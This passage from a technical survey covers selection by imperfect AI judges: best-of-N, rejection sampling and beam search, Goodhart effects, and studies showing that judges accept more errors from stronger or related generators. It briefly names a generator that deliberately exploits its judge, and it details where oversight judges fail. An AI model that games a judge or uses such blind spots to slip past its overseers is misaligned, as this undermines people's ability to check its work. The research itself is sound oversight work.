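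Selection can therefore do worse than a single draw only if the judge's errors depend on quality, though the judge need not be biased towards bad work on average. The same post describes a judge whose errors average zero at every level of quality but are huge on very bad candidates, where they are equally likely to be positive or negative. Bad candidates with negative errors never win, so the top of the ranking fills with those the judge happened to overrate. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a similar case, in which worse candidates tend to get larger errors and expected quality falls to the lowest possible value as the threshold rises.

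Light tails are no protection when errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge is exact on very good and very bad candidates, and makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on candidates within one standard deviation of average. Ordinary candidates with lucky errors then outnumber exceptional ones at the top of the scale, and quality stops rising. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at the generator's average. A direct calculation gives one standard deviation above it, because the best of the ordinary candidates need the least luck.)

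### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by cause. The derivation above shows the regressional effect, which occurs with any inexact measure because selecting for the measure also selects for its noise. This category includes both the noisy judge and the random glitches, so the effect can be mild or eliminate the whole gain, depending on the tails of the distributions.

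The blind spot is closer to what they call an extremal effect, in which selection reaches candidates unlike those on which anyone checked the measure. This can happen because the judge learned a simplified rule that was accurate enough for ordinary candidates. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to reward length without limit, and strong selection will then find answers that are far too long. It can also happen because the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track changes, as when wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

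Manheim and Garrabrant's other two kinds of effect don't arise from selection alone. A causal effect arises when someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, for instance by instructing the generator to write longer answers because long answers have scored well. An adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goals, such as a generator that deliberately exploits the judge. A later section covers that case.

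### What happens with real judges

Early experiments with learned judges found that selecting harder on the judge's score first improved quality and then reduced it. Cobbe and colleagues saw this on school mathematics when their judge ranked very large numbers of solutions. Gao and colleagues then studied it systematically. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" scoring model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller judges to predict its preferences. As they selected harder on a small judge's score, the gold score rose, peaked and declined. Larger judges and more training data reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent errors could not have produced the decline, which they attribute mainly to extremal effects.

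To check for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open judges. They also used one of the judges to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions were close to normal, and none was clearly heavy-tailed. If the errors are also light-tailed and are independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed could not occur. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest the more harmful of the two failures, that errors depend on quality and the outputs a judge overrates most also tend to be bad. The evidence is indirect, because they measured scores rather than errors and the two groups studied different judges. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to reveal much about flaws that affect one output in a million.

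Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the gain from best-of-N depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. They trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates on each of 128 prompts. The quality gain at the best N for each judge grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest judge the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either formula, multiplying the data by ten adds only a modest, roughly constant amount to this peak gain.

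All the experiments with gold models measure how far a small judge departs from a larger one, but not how the larger judge departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The ROC curve and the limit for large N

When answers are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues describe exactly how well a ranking judge performs on a given question. Any threshold on the score turns the judge into an accept-or-reject judge with its own true acceptance rate T and false acceptance rate F. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots T against F as the threshold moves, from the origin, where the judge accepts nothing, to the point where it accepts everything. This curve and the base accuracy p together determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling.

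Selection from a very large pool uses only the extreme top of the scale, which corresponds to the part of the curve next to the origin. Let T′(0) be the slope of the curve there, meaning the rate at which correct candidates reach the highest scores divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. As N grows, accuracy approaches:

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula for an accept-or-reject judge, with T′(0) in place of T/F. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong one can, the limit is 100 percent.

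With only two candidates, the gain depends instead on the area under the curve, A, which is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. Moving from one candidate to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1). Because the area averages over the whole scale, the top one percent of scores hardly affects it.

The next table shows the consequences for three judges, each with a p of 10 percent and an area of about 0.80. The lenient judge, from the theorem example, rates 80 percent of correct proofs and 20 percent of wrong ones as good. The strict judge rates 62 percent of correct proofs and 2 percent of wrong ones as good. The flawed judge matches the lenient one, except that it scores 1 percent of wrong proofs higher than any correct proof. The lenient judge rates all of that 1 percent as good. Best-of-N breaks ties at random.

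| Candidates (N) | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Flawed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| 16 | 31% | 58% | 27% |
| 100 | 31% | 77% | 13% |
| No limit | 31% | 78% | 0% |

No practical experiment with two candidates could tell these judges apart, and even with four, identifying the strict one would take a large sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N and rejection sampling share this problem. In both, judges with nearly identical results at small N can approach an accuracy of either 0 or 100 percent as N grows. A developer who wants to know how a judge will perform at N = 1,000 has to examine the candidates it ranks in roughly the top thousandth.

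The flawed judge also illustrates when extra candidates can lower accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen only if the curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere as the threshold loosens. On that part of the scale, a higher score means an answer is less likely to be correct. If the curve is concave, best-of-N never gets worse with more candidates, though how much it will eventually improve is still unpredictable.

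### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when both use the same number of candidates on average. With the strict judge in the table, rejection sampling accepts the first proof rated good, which takes 12.5 draws on average and is right 78 percent of the time, while best-of-16 is right 58 percent of the time. Rejection sampling keeps drawing until a proof is rated good, then stops. Best-of-16 draws all 16 proofs even when the first is rated good, and has to return a poorly rated one if none is rated good. The advantage disappears as computation grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

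In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and two larger Qwen3 models judged the answers. On both sets, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at low computation, but best-of-N caught up as computation increased. On GSM8K, the judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well when there were few candidates, and a gap appeared only as the number grew.

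The shared limit assumes the developer keeps tightening the standard. With the flawed judge, a developer could instead accept any proof rated good or better, and would be right 31 percent of the time no matter how many draws it took. Best-of-N has no fixed standard, so with enough candidates it always finds the overrated proofs.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) qualifies the comparison for developers who want to limit how far selection shifts outputs from the generator's usual ones. Accepting the first candidate that passes ignores any such limit, and with the strict judge it makes every accepted proof 12.5 times as likely as before. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a variant that stays within the limit by sometimes accepting a candidate that the judge rejected. They find that such methods suit tight limits and best-of-N suits loose ones.

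### Distance from the generator

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with selection to its probability without, averaged over the selected outputs.

For best-of-N this has a simple form. Suppose that a share u of the generator's outputs score below a given candidate. That candidate wins only if the other N − 1 all fall in that share, so selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm gives:

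divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. Researchers long treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If the generator has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any N. The formula is nearly exact when the N candidates rarely include duplicates.

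Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the generator, and it also guarantees that no output becomes more than N times as likely as it was. If the generator produces a disastrous output once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million. This protection fades as N approaches the number of attempts the generator typically needs to produce a bad output, as happened between 100 and 1,000 candidates with the judge that had the blind spot.

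A small divergence alone guarantees much less. Suppose that training, rather than best-of-N, raises the probability of some kind of output from one in a billion to one in a thousand and changes nothing else. The divergence is about 0.013, compared with the formula's 0.19 for choosing between just two candidates. If the judge overrates those outputs by a million points, the average score rises by 1,000 with no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can always be made arbitrarily high while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because the divergence depends on how the probabilities of outputs change, not on how much harm each output does.

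Aouad and colleagues show that if quality is normally distributed, a divergence of K limits the average gain to √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-16 this limit is about 1.9, slightly more than the 1.77 a perfect judge achieves. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the average loss has the same limit. That limit does not hold for a generator that occasionally produces something disastrous, because very bad outputs are then more common than a normal distribution implies.

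Divergence has been more useful for describing how quality changes under one fixed method. Gao and colleagues found that, for best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the judge. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Under the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The decline is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain, assuming the formula held that far. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did for a similar change in score.

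## A stronger generator makes the same judge less reliable

Developers regularly replace generators with better ones, while the people or models judging them may improve more slowly. Whether selection passes the durability test depends on how a better generator affects T and F.

### Fifteen models judging one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly. The study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge. Its 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The judges saw up to eight of these answers per problem from each generator, without the reference answer, and wrote out their reasoning before marking each answer correct or incorrect.

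Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so a simple average would compare their errors on hard problems with weak generators' errors on easy ones. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues calculated F only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and T only on problems that every generator got right at least once. T was mostly above 70 percent and rose a little as generators got stronger, while F rose much more. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent of those from Qwen3-32B.

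The same trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. It persisted when Zhou and colleagues tried a judge with 235 billion parameters, judges that reason at length before deciding, and a prompt telling the judge to solve the problem first.

On harder problems, judges accepted fewer correct answers, while F showed no consistent trend. Judges probably rejected more correct answers because they often work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and so rejected the correct answer, 1/3. In 39 percent of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. An overseer of advancing systems is likely to face both harder tasks, which tend to lower T, and stronger generators, which tend to raise F.

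### Coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong models make errors with few surface signs. In one of their examples, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose odd primes, so the chance is 26/36.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, detected the contradiction and found the right answer. GPT-4o made one early mistake, omitting the case where both people choose 2, but its later steps were consistent and led to 25/36. The same judge repeated GPT-4o's reasoning and accepted the answer, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's response.

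To check the explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing conclusions. These flaws became rarer as generators got stronger. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is a correlation and GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some errors in the more polished answers.

Much newer judges have a similar weakness. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that judges' errors concentrate on responses with few, subtle faults. Every judge tested, including GPT-6 Sol, performed close to chance on step-by-step reasoning that did not involve arithmetic.

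### What happens to the accepted answers

Suppose T is 95 percent and both generators are right half the time. Putting the two measured values of F into the precision formula, we find that 75 percent of accepted answers are correct with the weaker generator and 53 percent with the stronger one. With no judge, 50 percent would be correct.

In practice, a stronger generator is also right more often, so p rises in the table too. The last column compares the share of accepted answers that are wrong with the share of all answers that are wrong.

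| Generator | p | F | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain from the judge | Reduction in wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 32% | 75% | 25 points | 50% |
| Stronger, equal p | 50% | 83% | 53% | 3 points | 7% |
| Stronger, higher p | 80% | 83% | 82% | 2 points | 10% |
| Stronger still, same F | 95% | 83% | 96% | 0.6 points | 12% |
| Hypothetical: higher p, old F | 80% | 32% | 92% | 12 points | 61% |

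The accuracy of accepted answers climbs from 75 to 82 to 96 percent, but nearly all of that accuracy now comes from the generator. Someone who tracked only this figure might mistake the rise for better oversight. The judge's gain has to shrink somewhat as errors become rarer, but that explains only part of the loss. At a p of 80 percent, a judge that still caught errors at the old rate would have added 12 points instead of 2, as the last row shows.

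Zhou and colleagues measured the same decline when judges actually selected answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, selection improved fairly weak generators the most. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, it cut the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 points. This helps a developer who wants accuracy at low cost, but the gap narrowed partly because the judge helped the better model less.

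On the same problems, a randomly drawn answer from Qwen3-4B was right 93.8 percent of the time, and one selected by GPT-4o was right 95.4 percent of the time. GPT-4o answering alone was right 95.2 percent of the time, and a difference of 0.2 points on so few problems could easily be chance. The advantage of selection was that GPT-4o wrote fewer tokens (word fragments), about 190 to judge an answer compared with about 480 to produce one.

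Zhou and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and found that GPT-4o's advantage narrowed as the generator got stronger. Against strong generators, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. In verbal reasoning, both accepted over half of the strongest generator's wrong answers. GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did, but was still slightly better overall because it also accepted more correct answers. This comparison covers only one step up in judge quality, and larger steps may help more.

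### Two meanings of "more false positives"

Iyengar finds more false positives with stronger generators, whereas Stroebl and colleagues found more with weaker ones, using the same kind of programming tests as judges. In Iyengar's results on the HumanEval tasks, the false positive rate rose from 1.5 percent for the early chatbot Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o, and it correlated closely with ability across 17 models.

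Iyengar presents this as a replication but reports F, while Stroebl and colleagues reported one minus the precision. With T at 100 percent, for example, the two can move in opposite directions.

| Out of 100 answers | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong but accepted | 16 | 10 |
| Accepted share of wrong answers (F) | 20% | 50% |
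| Wrong share of accepted answers | 44% | 11% |

The judge misses half of the strong generator's errors and only a fifth of the weak one's. The answers it accepts are still much more reliable with the strong generator, because that generator made few errors to begin with. A user deciding whether to trust an accepted answer from the strong generator needs to know the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 11 percent, while an overseer guarding against the generator being less reliable than it seems needs F, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the strong generator's base accuracy dropped to 20 percent on a new kind of task and F stayed at 50 percent, two thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong.

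### Leniency or lost discrimination

F could rise because the judge has become more likely to accept any answer from the stronger model, right or wrong, or because it has become worse at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones. The first problem is easier to fix, at least for a judge that gives scores, because the developer can raise the score needed for acceptance.

Iyengar tested this with 19 scoring models on competition mathematics. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. These judges had scored the larger model's answers higher across the whole range. A uniform shift would not affect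 best-of-N, because it compares candidates from the same generator.

However, the result covers only two generators from one family, and the correction requires a set of the new generator's answers that are known to be correct. Overseers may not have such a set for tasks that humans can't check. The correction also doesn't work for pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold to adjust.

Other evidence suggests that judges become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked judges to pick the better of two answers from the same generator, one right and one wrong. General leniency cannot explain a failure on this task, since it would favour both answers equally. They trained judges on pairs from weaker generators, which solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style problems, and tested them on pairs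 from stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Accuracy fell for all three judge models and all three training methods.

Retraining judges on the stronger generators' answers consistently helped, and the judges remained about as good on the older answers. So a developer can update a judge along with its generator if someone can label the new answers. Singh and colleagues had answer keys for every problem, but without answer keys, the labels would have to come from the kind of judge that needs updating.

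### Errors the judge shares with the generator

The largest drop in the figures from Zhou and colleagues may have a second cause. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. If related models share blind spots, those may explain some of the difference between 32 and 83 percent. Shared blind spots cannot explain the whole trend, which also appears with judges from other families.

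*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks to see how a judge's value depends on whether it and the generator belong to the same model family. It measured that value as the judge's precision minus the generator's base accuracy. Judges added most when the generator came from another family, less when it came from the same family, and least when they judged their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

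Part of the reason may be that recent models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a finished answer are then the ones that this checking missed, so a second check by the same model is likely to miss them too.

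Judges accepted more of a generator's errors when the two models' solutions were more similar in content, even when the models came from different families. Solutions can also be similar because both models are accurate, so this finding alone does not isolate the effect of shared mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are separately from how accurate they are. Its similarity measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracies would produce by chance, and it treats two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Across nine judges and 39 models, the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's,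 although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. If that continues, a judge from another company will be less independent of the generator than it is now. However, this trend concerns models of about equal ability. A weak judge may share fewer specific mistakes with a much stronger generator but still miss many of the generator's mistakes because they are too subtle.

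A judge that solves the problem and compares answers is especially vulnerable to shared errors, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images. When a model answered again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time.

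Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, every judge was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. A judge that would accept another model's error half the time would therefore accept its own between 70 and 90 percent of the time.

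This dependence affects how developers should test a judge. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of false acceptance as varying from one wrong answer to the next. Some of the generator's errors may almost never pass, while others may pass nearly every time. A judge can do very well on errors that researchers inserted by hand, or on another model's errors, and still accept many of the generator's own. The paper therefore recommends measuring false acceptance on the generator's own mistakes, which means repeating the measurement whenever the generator changes.

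### Tests on newer models

The strongest models in the studies by Zhou, Lu and Goel and their colleagues are now several generations old. Newer tests mostly compare judges with each other, so they are better evidence of how low F can go than of how it changes when the generator improves.

Some judges do much better than the worst figures above. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that GPT-5, judging solutions to very difficult open-ended mathematics problems, accepted 86 percent of correct solutions and 6 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of more than 13. The ratio for Qwen2.5-72B judging Qwen3-32B was about 1.1, if the judge accepted 95 percent of correct solutions. But GPT-5 was among the best models available at the time, so its success is weak evidence about judges that are less capable than their generators. The weaker judges in the same test marked nearly every step as correct.

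It is less clear how far a judge can lag behind the generator. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that smaller open models trail the frontier by at most about 10 percent in balanced accuracy, the average of T and the share of wrong proofs rejected. But the smaller models were substantially more likely to accept flawed proofs, which is the error that extra sampling makes worse. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports abandoning three cheaper models as proof judges because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards particular generators. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that even the 20 frontier judges it tested agree with expert graders less well than experts agree with each other.

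When models write programs to check answers, the balance of errors can be quite different. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write checkers for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model that wrote them, the checkers accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions, but they also accepted only 4 to 21 percent of invalid ones (F). Drawing more samples can make up for the rejected valid solutions, but F may not stay low as generators improve. The HumanEval tests are also programs, and in Iyengar's data they accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions when those came from stronger models.

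The most encouraging result comes from *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which covers research-level computer science. GPT-5.5 wrote proofs in discussion with a model acting as judge, and one of the researchers reviewed ten that had passed and found them all correct. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, ten in a row would still be correct about 6 percent of the time. The result also measures precision, not F, so a strong generator could have produced it even with an undemanding judge.

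## Search that lets the judge steer partial work

In search, the judge scores work before it is finished, whereas in every method so far it has seen only finished candidates. The generator proposes several versions of the next step, the judge scores each resulting partial solution, and the procedure drops the low-scoring ones and extends the rest. Researchers often call this tree search because the partial solutions branch like a tree.

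### Beam search on a short problem

Beam search is one of the simplest versions. After every step it keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 2 or 5. The beam holds two partial solutions, and the generator writes four candidates per round.

| Round | Candidate step | Correct? | Judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
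| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 of 5 | Yes | 0.9 | Kept |
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2 and 25 of 5 | No | 0.5 | Kept |
| 1 | Every second number qualifies, so the answer is 50 | No | 0.3 | Dropped |
| 1 | 2 × 5 = 10, so count the multiples of 10 | No | 0.2 | Dropped |
| 2 | 50 + 20 − 10 counted twice = 60 | Yes | 0.8 | Kept |
| 2 | 50 + 20 = 70 | No | 0.6 | Kept |
| 2 | 50 + 25 − 10 counted twice = 65 | No | 0.5 | Dropped |
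| 2 | 50 + 25 = 75 | No | 0.4 | Dropped |

The search returns 60, the right answer, and spends nothing on finishing two solutions that had already gone wrong.

Suppose the judge had given the correct step in round 2 a score of 0.45. The beam would hold 70 and 65, and the only correct path would be gone. Beam search never returns to a path it has dropped, so in a longer problem, later judgements could not repair the mistake. Best-of-N would also pass over a correct solution with a low score, but that solution would still exist, and a test or a second judge could find it.

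### How errors compound over steps

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt is then correct once in 1,024 tries. If a judge can always tell whether a single step is right, the generator can redraw each step until it is right, which takes two draws per step on average, or 20 in all.

Judging each step has a large advantage over judging whole solutions, even with an imperfect judge. Suppose the generator gets each of ten steps right half the time and redraws any step the judge rejects. If the judge accepts 90 percent of correct steps and 10 percent of wrong ones, each accepted step is correct 90 percent of the time, and all ten are correct 35 percent of the time. If the judge instead applied the same two rates to whole solutions, accepted solutions would be correct less than 1 percent of the time, because the judge could improve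 the odds only once.

However, accuracy falls with each added step. For two judges with different ratios of T to F, the table shows the chance that all steps are correct.

| Steps | No judge | T/F = 9 | T/F = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | Nearly 0 | 0.5% | 61% |

The judge with the ratio of 9 easily passes the single-draw test at every length and fails the reliance test at all of them.

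When the generator can redraw, wrong rejections only require extra draws, but in beam search they also compound from round to round. If each round has a 5 percent chance of dropping the last correct path, a correct path survives ten rounds 60 percent of the time and 50 rounds 8 percent of the time.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. It tested a value judge, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer, and a step judge, which estimates whether the latest step is correct.

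They compared search with repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, from 1 to 32, and measured coverage. On GSM8K, search under the step judge led by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search under the value judge at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search under the step judge trailed by nearly 30 points on MATH at 32 solutions.

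This way of counting favours search, because the generator wrote eight candidate steps for each path in the beam. Search's early lead therefore came partly from extra computation, and search later fell behind despite this advantage.

The deficit was generally larger on harder problems. The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

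| Difficulty | Value judge, 1 solution | Value judge, 32 solutions | Step judge, 1 solution | Step judge, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution several times, and counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches guided by the value judge, the generator had produced viable partial solutions, but the judge ranked them all too low to be kept. In the other failures, the generator produced none at some step.

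Viable paths survived more often when Yu and colleagues chose paths by a lottery weighted by the judge's scores instead of keeping the top-ranked ones. On MATH, a lottery close to pure chance improved survival by 6.1 points, and one close to the judge's ranking improved it by 2.8. The lottery may help because the top-ranked paths resemble each other and share the same flaw, while randomly chosen paths are more varied.

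Coverage overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, however, because someone still has to pick the right solution out of the 32. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the methods' final answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter generator and its matching step judge. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent and the best beam search 71.9 percent, a difference that chance could explain, even though search generated considerably more text.

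Cinquin and colleagues also found that the judge's scores predicted final correctness less well early in a solution. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. In a search that kept only one path, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not improve accuracy.

### How accurate a judge must be to support a wider search

A better judge can make beam search worthwhile. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges in the same search, using three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was a trained step judge, and the other was the generator's own confidence in its text. With 16 candidates per round, the trained judge raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single attempt. The confidence score left one generator's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the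 other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

Dalal and colleagues estimate the largest useful number of candidates per round from two quantities: the quality gap between correct and wrong candidates (Δ) and the standard deviation of the judge's errors (σ). The luckiest of n − 1 wrong candidates gets a boost of roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Search should help while this boost is smaller than Δ, which gives:

largest useful pool = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

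If the gap equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. It rises to 16 at 2.33σ and 91 at 3σ, so a modest improvement in the judge allows a much wider search.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes exactly one correct candidate in a pool of any size, which makes every added candidate wrong. Dalal and colleagues compared search with single attempts, not with best-of-N, so their gains are not evidence that judging steps is better than judging whole solutions.

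### Backtracking

Beam search cannot undo a mistake, so a natural remedy is to let the search go back. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this works. Its ideal judge gives the exact value of every partial output, meaning the average score of the finished outputs that the generator would produce from it. Standard guided decoding picks each step with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the judge's value for the result. With exact values, the probability of each finished output is proportional to the generator's probability for it times its score.

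Small errors can ruin those proportions. In one of the paper's examples, the generator writes random strings of the letters "a", "b" and "c", and any string without a "c" is good. The judge is exact except that it overrates partial strings ending in "a" by a small factor. If it overrates them by 10 percent, guided decoding picks "a" 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 10,000 letters, the typical count of "a" rises from about 5,000 to about 5,240, far outside the normal range. The procedure still produces only good strings, but almost never a typical one.

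In another example, the score for each step arrives one step late. The ideal procedure would choose the better of two options 73 percent of the time. Guided decoding chooses it 50 percent of the time, the same as with no judge, because the late score cannot help with the current choice, although it could still show that the previous choice was a mistake.

VGB, the method Rohatgi and colleagues propose, uses this late information. At each move, it can extend the partial output by a step or delete the last step. It weights each extension as standard guided decoding does, and weights deletion by the judge's value for the current partial output. If the judge overrated that output, its extensions tend to have lower values, which makes deletion the more likely move.

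VGB's main guarantee requires the judge's value for every unfinished output to be within a fixed factor of the truth, for example between half and double, and the score for finished outputs to be exact. VGB then gets as close as desired to the ideal proportions, and the number of moves per run grows roughly with the square of the output's length, however the judge's errors are arranged.

A weak judge may fail both conditions. It fails the first if a blind spot leads it to give a viable path a value near zero. The second assumes that someone can already evaluate finished work, which a weak judge often cannot do, though a proof checker can. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs only a form of average accuracy and no exact final score. It guarantees that the method gives most good outputs a reasonable chance of appearing, but it does not solve the problem of recognising them.

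The experiments were small, with tasks such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a short program. VGB usually matched the ideal distribution better than standard guided decoding, but in most cases it needed more computation.

Beam search can fail even with an exact judge if the judge scores each partial answer by the average final score of its completions. Suppose one opening step always leads to a final score of 0.002, while another leads to a perfect score of 1 in one completion out of 1,024 and to zero otherwise. The averages are 0.002 and about 0.001, so a narrow beam keeps the first option and discards the only one that can reach a perfect score. Rohatgi and colleagues construct such a case and show that sampling in proportion to value does far better.

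### Small models steering large ones

The weak-to-strong search of Zhou and colleagues, introduced earlier, is a favourable case in which the judge is weaker than the generator. The large model writes several short continuations of each text in the beam, and a pair of small models scores them. Under certain assumptions, the pair's score for an unfinished text tracks how good the finished text is likely to be, so the method needs no separately trained judge of partial work.

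Zhou and colleagues also used the same score for best-of-N, with as many candidates as the search generated per round. On instruction following, search did better than best-of-N, which gave little or no improvement over the large models alone. Search raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 16.0 to 20.1 percent.

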